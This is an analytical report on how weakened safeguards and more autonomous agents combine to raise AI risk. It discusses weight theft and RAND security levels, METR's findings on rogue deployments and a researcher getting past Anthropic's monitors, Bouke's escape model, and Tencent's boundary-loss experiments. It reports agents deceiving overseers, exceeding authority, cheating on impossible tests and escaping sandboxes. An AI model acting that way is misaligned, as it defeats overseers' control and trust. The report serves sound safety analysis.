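Testers have a good reason to switch off refusals, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it declines to try. They don't have the same reason to switch off monitors, which can watch a model without limiting what it tries. A company that turns off both for a test removes more protection than the test requires.

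These admissions concern tests and don't show how companies treat models that do everyday coding and research. Anthropic does monitor its own agents, using the system in which METR's employee found a flaw. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted OpenAI's disclosure that outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. It is plausible that internal safeguards are often missing, but Gioino reports no figures from Chan or Manning, so it is unclear how often.

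### Cyberattacks with borrowed models

Weak user-facing safeguards can lead to harm even when the product is a plain chatbot that does not act autonomously. xAI received a failing grade for current harms in the Future of Life Institute's index. Reviewers criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images, including images of minors.

It is harder to blame loosened safeguards for the recent rise in AI-assisted hacking. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers take software designed for testing an organisation's own defences and use it to direct AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little. They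 can find a forgotten access key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

The NCSC attributed the low cost largely to this software, combined with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Criminals can use either source without a leading developer loosening its safeguards. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters and may be able to train away its refusals. A commercial model accessed through a reseller may still have its filters, but the developer doesn't know who the real customer is. Better account checks might help with resellers, but stricter filters on commercial models wouldn't affect open ones. Martin gives no figures for how many attacks relied on each source, and no example of an attack made possible by a developer relaxing its filters.

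It is debatable whether an open release is itself a loosened safeguard. Mistral told Axios that businesses can build the controls they need into its open models. But criminals can leave those controls out, and the developer cannot add them later.

Even strict filters on every model might not have changed much. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. Some of the rise may also reflect attackers switching to new tools rather than more attacks overall. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation grow in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities.

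Filters on the most capable models may matter more from now on. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise UK AISI had built. If a developer relaxed its filters on such a model, criminals could gain an ability they cannot get from a cheap open model.

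The shift to agents also contributes to this kind of misuse. A criminal who learns about an attack from a chatbot still has to carry it out, whereas an agent can try thousands of targets unattended. Agents have contributed at least as much to the recent rise in AI-assisted hacking as any loosening of safeguards by the leading developers.

### Novices in a laboratory

Biological weapons are a main target of companies' misuse filters. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much help people could get from AI models with safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore resembles a world in which developers had removed that safeguard. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks, the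 participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

About as many people completed the three core tasks with AI (four, or 5.2%) as without it (five, or 6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five individual tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

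The trial cannot rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but far fewer participants finished. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, whereas a real attacker would have to find the equipment and materials.

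A larger problem is the age of the models. Participants started in June 2025 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available for roughly the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. All of these models are more than a year old. They often gave wrong answers in one of the hardest tasks, and newer models may do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because more specialised AI tools have appeared and novices are likely to get better at using them. Anthropic noted that laboratory trials in general have this problem, because stronger models are available by the time researchers finish one.

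The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that removing classifiers in mid-2025 would not have turned many novices into capable virologists, but it is poor evidence about the effects of removing them now. It also did not test experts, who can recognise wrong answers and ask better questions, and so might gain more from a model without filters.

### An agent that nobody misused

Misuse filters are built to detect signs that someone intends harm, but a loss of control may happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a company asks its agent to speed up a slow payroll system. The agent finds an administrator's password and uses it to turn off the security checks that cause the delay. The request was innocent, so the model had no reason to refuse it. A filter for weapons or fraud would probably register only a change of settings. A permission limit could have kept the agent away from the password,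 and a monitor could have stopped the agent before it changed anything.

Some filters protect against both misuse and loss of control. A filter that blocks malicious code can stop an attack whether a criminal or the agent itself initiated it, so disabling cybersecurity filters inside a company can also raise the risk of losing control of the agent. But such a filter works only when the agent's behaviour resembles a known kind of misuse, and an agent with broad access can do a lot of damage through ordinary commands.

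Pause rules do not restrain an agent that is already running, but they can give its developer time to build better monitors and permission limits before it trains or deploys a stronger one. UK AISI found that models are getting harder to monitor, which makes this time more valuable. An unconditional rule would require a company whose monitors had not kept up with its models to pause until they did. Anthropic's current policy lets the company continue if a careless rival is close behind, which is also when it has the strongest reason to skimp on monitors.

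## Weak security

In the payroll example, the agent could turn off the security checks only because someone had left an administrator's password within its reach. A thief on the same network could have used that password too. Weak security therefore raises the risks of both misuse and loss of control, often through the same gap.

Three kinds of control close such gaps. Access limits determine which people and programs can open a file. Isolation cuts sensitive computers off from the internet or from the rest of the company. Logging records what happens, so that staff can notice an intruder and trace the damage.

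These controls can stop a program as well as a person. Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. A copy can leave the company in about four and a half hours over a line that carries one gigabit a second. If the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the copy takes 200 days, whether a spy is sending the files or the model is trying to copy itself. RAND (2024) includes such limits in its framework for protecting weights. Some of the experts it interviewed thought the limits would be very useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and disruptive.

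### What a thief gains

A stolen model is cheap to use. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but RAND put the cost of running a frontier model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, a thief could generate 750,000 words for under $5.

A stolen model runs without the developer's filters, account bans and monitors, which stay on the developer's servers. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, adds that a thief can remove the model's safety training. The thief wouldn't need to do this with some models. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, notes that companies keep versions without safeguards for testing, and "model organisms" that researchers have trained to misbehave. The essay recommends stronger security for internal models that are riskier than the company's best public one.

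Model theft can lead to loss of control as well as misuse, because the thief may be less careful than the developer. If a developer discovers that its model sometimes disables monitors during long tasks, it can retrain or withdraw its own copies but not the stolen one. The thief may not know about the problem, and may be running the model as an agent with no monitors.

A theft could also speed up the race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A rival that stole the leader's weights could close such a gap at once, and the leader would then have less time for testing. Anthropic has promised to delay a highly capable model if no competitor will soon have one,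 but that promise would no longer apply after such a theft.

Protecting the weights preserves only part of a lead, however. A lead also depends on the know-how for building the next model, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Rivals can also train their own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the rival only needs to ask the model questions. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies said in September that six China-based companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale.

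If other developers would match a stolen model within a year anyway, the theft mostly makes its dangers arrive sooner. But those months matter when a developer has held a model back to give others time to repair their software, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in which an unauthorised group reached the model through a contractor's access on the day the restricted programme began, but it does not say that anyone copied the weights.

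RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The small number is only weak evidence of good security. National security experts told RAND that the public never learns about the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states.

### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribery, stolen passwords and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should usually stop.

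| Level | Attackers | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs and multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, and a log of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying, and two independent layers of security |
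| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most top-priority operations | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use, and eight layers |

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though some were much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly SL3 a year later, with a few SL4 measures in place at Anthropic. Both are informal judgments by outsiders, and they are hard to check because companies keep many details of their defences secret to avoid helping attackers.

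If the estimates are about right, security improved over that year. But models also became more dangerous to lose. SL3 is not designed to stop state hackers, who have the most to gain from a leading model. According to thezvi, Anthropic's current scaling policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company has not promised to follow on its own.

SL5 is further off. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to adopt it by about 2028, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* presents a first version of the requirements.

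Higher security levels slow down everyone who works with the models, so competition makes them harder to reach. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more sacrifices in productivity and convenience than lower levels. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) records that the company doubted in May that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

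In its roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says its main security goal is to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements by July 2027. It also calls it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027. The models could therefore become much more valuable to thieves, and much more capable of breaking into computer systems, before the company finishes the improvements.

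Even so, companies sometimes put security ahead of speed. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, though no incident had forced it to. Six weeks is a substantial delay when rivals are only a few months apart.

### The Binance theft

Hackers can also exploit an AI system without stealing it. On 29 October 2026, they took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* identifies them as North Korean and describes an operation that began in June. They gained access to two engineers' computers through a fake job interview and malicious software hidden in an advertisement. On 20 October,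 they used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help reach two more.

Ori Segal, the head of a security company, told the newspaper that every other step was conventional and needed no AI. The hackers reused login details, for example, and exploited an overly broad permission to deploy software. Segal thinks this is the first large incident on the public record in which attackers used the victim's own AI tools.

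The theft was misuse, since people planned it and chose the target. Segal does not make clear how autonomous the AI tool was or whether the hackers needed it. But a company that connects an AI tool to its engineers' systems gives anyone who takes over the tool another way into those systems. The more the tool can do on its own, the more useful it is to an intruder. Refusal training offers limited protection, because an intruder's request to open a file or update a program may look like an ordinary request from staff.

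Better security could have interrupted the operation at several points. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards. Narrower permissions would have limited what the hackers could do with each computer they reached. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* that the exchange has since rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials linked to the affected engineers.

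Narrower permissions would also have constrained the AI tool if it had malfunctioned or pursued a goal of its own. If an agent had caused a loss this large by itself, the loss would have been more than four times Apollo's $1.4 billion limit for a deviation.

### When the intruder is already inside

Thiergart advises companies to treat AI systems as a new kind of insider threat. Like an employee, an internal agent has a legitimate reason to be on the network. It reads code, starts programs and sometimes helps train other models.

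RAND's levels place insiders at SL3 and leading state hackers at SL4. A capable agent could combine an employee's access with some of a state hacker's skills, so it does not fit neatly into either level. Agents also increase the number of insiders. Some of RAND's experts wanted companies to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. If a company cuts that number to 30, but each person runs 20 agents with the same access, it has 630 potential insiders.

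METR examined this danger in its *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026), which covers agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally from 16 February to 16 March. METR could read the unedited chains of thought of each company's most capable internal models. It assessed each company's whole setup, because the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on where it runs.

In the report, METR examined whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that keeps working on its own without anyone's knowledge or approval. METR divided the question into means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether the attempts could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.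 According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

### Means

When results were easy to check, the agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much worse at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

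80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how David Rein, the METR employee who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for getting past it. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling the effective strategies from the ineffective ones. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, internet access and four days to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of four runs.

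A lasting deployment needs many more successful steps than a small one. If each suspicious action has a 5% chance of alerting someone, an agent has about a 60% chance of going unnoticed after 10 such actions and about a 0.6% chance after 100. Rein similarly expected that a misaligned model at Anthropic would have a reasonable chance of getting away with any one action, but would be caught within days or weeks if it tried to achieve much.

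The example assumes that each action carries a separate risk. An agent that disabled the monitor early could take the next hundred actions with far less risk. Good security therefore needs several independent layers, as RAND recommends, so that one failure does not expose everything.

### Motive

METR found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

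An agent can also want more computing power simply because it has run out. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to access an older model through a particular account. The account had no credit left, so Opus used a free model it found online instead, even though it had noted that the instructions called for the older one. A rogue deployment could start the same way, with an agent that takes extra computers to meet a deadline.

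This motive probably makes a lasting loss of control less likely than a desire for power would, because the agent has little reason to continue once the task is over. But it makes small violations more likely, since agents often run into resource limits.

### Opportunity

An agent's opportunities depend largely on how its developer has set up permissions and monitoring. METR found that real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Rein did this at Anthropic with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had been able to read his notes and planning. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they had to write out their reasoning on hard problems.

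Some of the weaknesses came from convenience. Agents often inherit all the permissions of the employee who runs them, which saves the employee from approving each step. Some work also took place outside the systems that monitored agents.

The weights themselves had better protection at some companies. 80,000 Hours reported that, as of May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to them. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and there was no public sign of one at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek. Such a rule can stop a dishonest engineer and an agent using that engineer's account. It works against the agent only if the second approver is a person who checks the request, rather than another agent or a colleague who approves everything.

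### How the three map onto the two routes

Means, motive and opportunity correspond closely to the three conditions for loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they divide between the two routes in the same way. Means and motive belong mostly to the shift to agents, since a system's agency largely determines how often it tries to exceed its limits. Opportunity belongs mostly to safety erosion, since it depends on permissions, monitors and the people who respond to alerts. These security measures largely determine how often the system's attempts succeed.

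The division is not perfect. Careless training can strengthen an agent's motive, for example by rewarding it for cheating that nobody notices. The shift to agents can also create opportunities without any cut to security. A company that gives its agents more access so that they can do more work weakens its defences, even if it keeps all its monitors.

Opportunity is easier to change quickly than motive or means. Within a day, Anthropic fixed one of the flaws Rein found. Changing a model's motives usually requires further training, and developers want its means to grow. Fixing such flaws can also help keep out human intruders, so a company worried only about spies still has reason to do much of the work that would contain an agent.

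The balance among the three has probably changed since March 2026. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. At the later rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of tasks that agents can complete would have grown about fivefold by early December. That growth is weak evidence about stealth, where agents were weakest. But UK AISI has since found that models have become better at escaping a weak simulated sandbox undetected, and OpenAI has released a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July. As agents gain the means for a rogue deployment and have less need to write out their plans, preventing one depends more on denying them the opportunity.

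### What the METR report could not establish

METR's evidence on opportunity was uneven. Only Anthropic had an investigator inside the company attacking its monitors, so the flaws found there do not show that its security was worse than that of the other three. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell which had the weakest defences.

Companies could withdraw silently, so the four that stayed may have been more confident in their security than the rest of the industry, and the public might not know if another company had joined and left. METR plans a similar assessment for late 2026 and wants clearer rules on what companies must disclose.

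### Where the same locks fall short

Some protections work against only one kind of intruder. Guards and background checks can stop a spy but not an AI agent. A limit on outgoing data can stop an agent from copying itself to another company's servers, but it won't stop a rogue deployment on the developer's own computers, because the weights don't have to leave. To catch that, the developer needs good records of who is using those computers and why.

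Agents also need access to do their jobs. A company can keep most of its staff away from the model weights, but an agent that helps train the next model has to work on systems that handle them. Stricter limits on access make the agent safer but less useful, so pressure to ship quickly also pushes companies to relax those limits.

Even very good security may fail against a sufficiently capable system. Thiergart thinks that nothing can contain a superintelligence indefinitely, but that strong containment could stop a dangerous model from immediately copying itself or taking over a data centre. That would give people time to find a better solution.

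## How the two routes combine in theory and experiment

Containment lowers the chance that an agent succeeds when it tries to exceed its limits, so its value depends on how often the agent tries. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) combines the two in a formula that shows how a change in one alters the importance of the other.

### Attempts and barriers

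The model follows an agent through a single run of up to K steps. At each step, the run can end in one of three ways: the agent finishes the job within its authority, stops safely by giving up or asking a person for help, or escapes, meaning that an action outside its authorised scope takes effect. Otherwise the run continues, even if a barrier has just blocked the agent from doing something forbidden.

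The chance of escape at each step is e = a × b. The attempt rate, a, is the chance that the agent tries something outside its scope. The barrier failure rate, b, is the chance that such an attempt takes effect because nothing blocks it.

Let h be the total chance that the run ends at a given step, in any of the three ways. If these chances stay constant, the run is still going at step t with probability (1 − h)^(t − 1), and it escapes at that step with probability e(1 − h)^(t − 1). Adding this up over K steps gives:

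Chance of escape within K steps = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K]

The part in square brackets is the chance that the run has ended by step K, and e/h is the share of endings that are escapes.

The shift to agents mostly raises a, and safety erosion mostly raises b, so the two factors divide roughly between the two routes, as means, motive and opportunity do. Agents also raise K because they take on longer jobs. Bouke divides the remedies similarly, with training and instructions acting mainly on a, and permissions and isolation mainly on b, but calls this a tendency rather than a strict division.

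The formula covers only the first escape. It does not include how much damage follows or whether people can undo it, so it applies more directly to deviations than to a permanent loss of control.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a run lasts up to 100 steps and that at each step the agent has a 2% chance of finishing the job and a 2% chance of stopping safely.

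| | a | b | Chance of escape within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent, strong barriers | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.12% |
| Bolder agent, strong barriers | 0.02 | 0.05 | 2.4% |
| Cautious agent, weak barriers | 0.001 | 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Bolder agent, weak barriers | 0.02 | 0.5 | 19.9% |

The bolder agent alone adds 2.3 percentage points to the risk, and the weaker barriers alone add 1.1. Together they add 19.8 points, more than the 3.4-point sum of their separate effects, because harm requires both an attempt and a barrier that fails. With 20 times as many attempts and barriers that fail 10 times as often, the chance of escape at each step is 200 times as high. The chance over the whole run rises somewhat less, about 160-fold, because an agent can escape only once per run.

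Suppose a company made both changes in one year and wants to know how much each contributed to the 19.8-point increase. If it counts the agent first, the agent accounts for 2.3 points and the eroded barriers for 17.5. If it counts the barriers first, they account for 1.1 points and the agent for 18.7. Both calculations are correct, and nothing in the model favours either order.

The Shapley value, a game theory convention for such cases, averages each factor's contribution over the possible orders in which the factors are added. It would assign 10.5 points to the agent and 9.3 to the barriers. That may be a fair way to divide the increase, but most of it still comes from the combination of the two.

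The company can calculate how much each remedy would reduce the risk. Restoring the strong barriers reduces it from 19.9% to 2.4%, and restoring the cautious agent reduces it to 1.2%. Halving a or halving b has exactly the same effect, reducing the risk to 11%, so the better remedy is whichever the company can carry out more cheaply or reliably.

Barriers that are already weak cannot get much worse. If the company with the bolder agent removed its remaining barriers entirely, b would only double, and the risk would rise from 19.9% to 33%. Erosion could do far more harm at a company with strong barriers, but an agent that made more attempts could still raise the risk a lot at a company like this one.

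### Giving up, and being stopped

An agent that gives up easily is safer even if a and b stay the same. In the riskiest case in the table, raising the chance of a safe stop at each step from 2% to 10% reduces the chance of escape from 19.9% to 7.7%.

Impossible tasks have the opposite effect, because the agent cannot end the run by finishing the job. The chance of escape in the riskiest case rises to 32%. If the agent also never gives up, the chance rises to 63%, and with unlimited steps escape becomes certain.

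Some experimental evidence suggests that models cheat less when they can flag a problem for a person. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a test by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in which the instructions contradict the grading, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time when it could flag the task. The result doesn't show whether the model tried to cheat less often or stopped sooner.

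A monitor helps in this model only if it can end the run or block an action. Suppose a monitor shuts down 5% of the remaining runs at each step, whatever the agent is doing. In the riskiest case, it would halve both the chance of escape, from 20% to 10%, and the share of runs that finish the job, from 40% to 20%. Customers would complain about the unfinished jobs straight away, and a company under competitive pressure might switch the monitor off. A monitor that blocked only forbidden actions would disrupt much less useful work, but it is harder to build, especially if the agent's reasoning is difficult to read.

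Limiting the length of runs also matters more when both a and b are high. An operator who would accept a 5% chance of escape could allow only five steps in the riskiest case. If only one of the two were high, the operator would need no limit, because the chance of escape would stay below 5% even in an endless run.

### Measuring the two factors

Researchers can rarely estimate the values in this formula. Of the 102 agent safety evaluations that Bouke examined, only 23 even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, and none released everything needed to estimate the full model. An evaluation that reports only successful violations cannot show whether a safe result came from a well-behaved agent or a good barrier.

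One exception is an experiment by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, which Bouke cites. One model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the barriers failed in about half of the runs with an attempt. Violations reached 85% when the model had tools, compared with none when it could only write text. This fits the claim that tools turn a bad tendency into harm, although a model without tools could not have carried out the actions.

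### A forgotten limit and an available action

The most direct test of how such factors combine is *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Tencent, a Chinese technology company. They ran five models through simulated jobs in 16 domains. The jobs included sorting a mailbox, handling a customer's refund and recovering from a faulty software release. No user had bad intentions, and the agent always had a permitted way to proceed.

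Ying and colleagues varied three factors separately. They could put the agent under pressure, for example with an approaching deadline. They could give it a working tool for a forbidden action partway through the job. And they could replace the record of the earlier part of the job with a summary that kept the goal but left out what the agent must not do.

The researchers counted a loss of control whenever an unauthorised action had an effect in the simulation. This is a low threshold because it includes actions that people could easily reverse. Most of the cases would rank no higher than "deviations" on Apollo's scale.

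The main study had 1,200 runs in six of the domains and covered every combination of the three factors. The table combines the runs with and without pressure, so each figure comes from 300 runs.

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent has its limits | 0% | 9.3% |
| Agent has lost its limits | 0% | 55% |

An agent cannot take a forbidden action that the simulation does not offer, so the zeros are less informative than they look. The simulation's design did not guarantee the result in the last column, where losing the limits raised the rate from 9.3% to 55%.

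Ying and colleagues then tried the dangerous combination, with pressure added, in the ten other domains. Agents lost control in 62% of 250 runs, with rates ranging from 30% for the most careful model to 92% for the least careful. When they repeated the 250 runs with the limits restored and the forbidden tools still working, the rate fell to 0%.

In a further 100 runs, no agent lost control when its history was shortened to a summary that preserved the limits. Summaries that left out the limits led to violations 87% of the time in the same four domains, so shortening the history was not the problem in itself.

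In one of these domains, the agent was instructed to prepare a plan for undoing a faulty software release but not to carry it out, and to wait for the person in charge of the release if a preliminary check failed. When the check failed, an agent whose summary omitted the instruction to wait changed the live system. The same model asked for permission when its summary included the instruction.

The fall to 0% does not mean that reminders always work. In the first six domains, agents that could still see their limits broke them in 28 of 300 runs when they had the chance. All the runs also took place in a simulation with a fixed set of tools, so agents could not invent new ways around a barrier.

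### Why pressure had little effect

Pressure raised the overall violation rate by only about 3 percentage points. Even when agents had lost their limits and had a forbidden action available, it raised the rate only from 49% to 61%.

Jiang and Tang found a stronger effect in older models. GPT-4o passed 71% of the rule-compliance checks under low pressure but only 55% under high pressure, while its task success rate rose from 61% to 69%. Asking the model to criticise its own plan first made the drop in compliance slightly larger.

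The most likely explanation is that Ying's agents always had a permitted way to proceed, whereas some of Jiang and Tang's tasks were impossible within the rules. A deadline matters less if an agent can meet it without breaking the rules. Jiang and Tang also tried hiding repeated failures and signs of urgency from the part of the agent that makes plans. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this reduced the drop in compliance from 22 points to about 13.

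Companies hurried by competition may give their agents more tasks that nobody has checked. Some of these tasks will be impossible, and an impossible task can make a usually well-behaved agent more likely to look for a forbidden way to complete it.

### An analogy that works both ways

None of the factors in the Tencent experiment is a company's decision, such as shortening a test, relaxing a policy or rushing a product to market. The experiment therefore bears on the two routes only by analogy.

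The analogy is also ambiguous, because the working tool and the lost limit could each belong to either route. The agent's ability to carry out a forbidden action looks like the shift to agents, because a system with more tools can do more. But in Bouke's model, the working tool makes the barrier failure rate 1, which mostly belongs with erosion, since better permissions would have blocked the action. The lost limit looks like safety erosion, because a careful developer would have made sure the summary kept it, yet in the same model it raises the attempt rate, which mostly belongs with agents.

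The experiment is therefore good evidence that attempts and weak barriers are much more dangerous together, but it cannot show which route contributes more. It also supports the idea that fixing either factor can be enough. The agents stopped breaking the rules in the ten new domains when they got their limits back, and they could not have broken them without the tool.

### When one factor changes the other

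The worked example changes a and b separately, but a company may not be able to change one without changing the other. Bouke notes that the product is exact as a matter of probability but doesn't separate the agent's contribution from that of its surroundings. An agent that meets a barrier may try something else, and whether the next barrier holds depends on what it tries.

A more capable agent can raise b because it is better at finding gaps. A sandbox that confined last year's model may not confine this year's, even if nobody has changed a setting. Anthropic's models have become steadily better at hacking. The company described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as its strongest models in cybersecurity at the time. Its *System Card* (2026) for the later Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test covered, but showed no sign that it could develop new kinds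 of attack.

If the bolder agent in the example is also twice as good at getting past strong barriers, b rises from 0.05 to 0.1 and its chance of escape rises from 2.4% to 4.7%. The risk increases even though the company has not cut any safety practice, because the same security is less effective against more capable models.

The attempt rate and the barrier failure rate can also move in opposite directions. Mythos 5.2 left Anthropic's weakened sandbox about one-thirteenth as often as Mythos 5, but when told to try, it was at least three times as likely as earlier models to escape UK AISI's weakest sandbox undetected. If both changes carried over to real work, the chance of escape at each step would be roughly a quarter of what it was. The two tests measured different things, so this only illustrates how better behaviour could outweigh greater skill.

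Safety erosion can also raise a through careless training. Developers train agents on large collections of tasks, and some contain mistakes that make an honest solution impossible. If an agent finds a trick that still gets full marks, training rewards the trick. A developer with more time could remove the faulty task or notice the cheating before it became a habit.

Some evidence supports part of this mechanism. Bouke cites a report in which OpenAI said that models in training broke their limits "when facing impossible tasks", in this case when files they needed were missing. Bouke also cites Huang and colleagues, who found that research agents tried more shortcuts as they went through more rounds of feedback. Neither finding shows how often a habit learned on faulty tasks persists after training, when the agent has a task it can do honestly.

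Some of the risk the simple model assigns to agents could therefore come from rushed training, and some of the risk it assigns to weak barriers could come from more capable agents.

### Barriers that fail together

Several barriers protect much less well when their failures aren't independent. Suppose an agent must get past three barriers, each of which misses 1 attempt in 10. If they fail independently, 1 attempt in 1,000 gets through. Now suppose that in 1% of cases a single mistake disables all three, perhaps because the same administrator account controls them. About 1.1% of attempts then get through, 11 times as many. A fourth barrier that the same mistake could disable would reduce this only to about 1.0%.

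Competition can create such common causes. A company too rushed to check which files an agent can open is probably also too rushed to check whether its logs work. METR's employee could avoid most of the monitoring at Anthropic by changing a single setting, so several monitors that relied on that setting would have given little more protection than one.

In 17 of the 22 incidents Bouke audited, agents had open internet access and at least one other weakness, such as an exposed password, a misconfigured permission or a public website they could use to pass messages. This count may exaggerate how often barriers fail together, because an attempt that gets past one barrier but fails at the next is less likely to be reported as an incident.

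Agents' runs can be correlated too. With the cautious agent and strong barriers, the chance of escape is 0.12% per run, but in 1,000 independent runs the chance of at least one escape is 71%. Bouke points out that copies of the same model, working on similar tasks in the same environment, may not be independent. If all 1,000 behaved identically, the chance of any escape would be 0.12%, but an escape would involve all of them at once. Correlation can thus make escapes rarer but much larger, and a company is more likely to succeed in containing one rogue agent than a thousand.

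If agents can communicate, one that finds a gap can tell the others. Bouke suggests testing whether groups that share their findings escape more often than separate agents with the same total number of steps.

### Agents that help test themselves

The two routes also affect each other over time, as developers use agents to build and test the next agents. Anthropic disclosed an early example in February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, its staff had used the model extensively to fix the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results.

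Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence the systems that measure it, and warned that teams on compressed schedules might accept code changes they did not fully understand. It did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since a model that had interfered with the evaluations could have hidden such evidence, though nothing suggests that Opus 4.6 did so.

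The model's release also drew criticism from thezvi, who argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that there had not been enough time for testing, although proper tests would probably have supported the release. The post also relays AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford's concern that Opus 4.6 and other Claude models had done so much of the evaluation.

Anthropic has since extended the practice to its own judgments about risk. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the danger from misaligned models. A model may well find errors that its developers missed. But if it shares a blind spot with the model under review, the review and the original tests could fail together, as barriers can.

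Tests also become less useful as models grow more capable. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the exercises in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its existing benchmarks to track progress in cybersecurity. The audit scores that cheema discusses suggest that more capable models may also recognise tests more often. Developers need time to replace tests that have become too easy or too recognisable, and faster development gives them less time to do so.

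Agents that speed up development can increase the pressure to cut testing, even if the company is no more careless than before. For example, a company might spend 12 weeks building each model and three weeks testing it, so testing takes up a fifth of the cycle. If agents halve the building time to six weeks and testing still takes three, testing takes up a third of the cycle, and cutting it becomes one of the easiest ways to release sooner.

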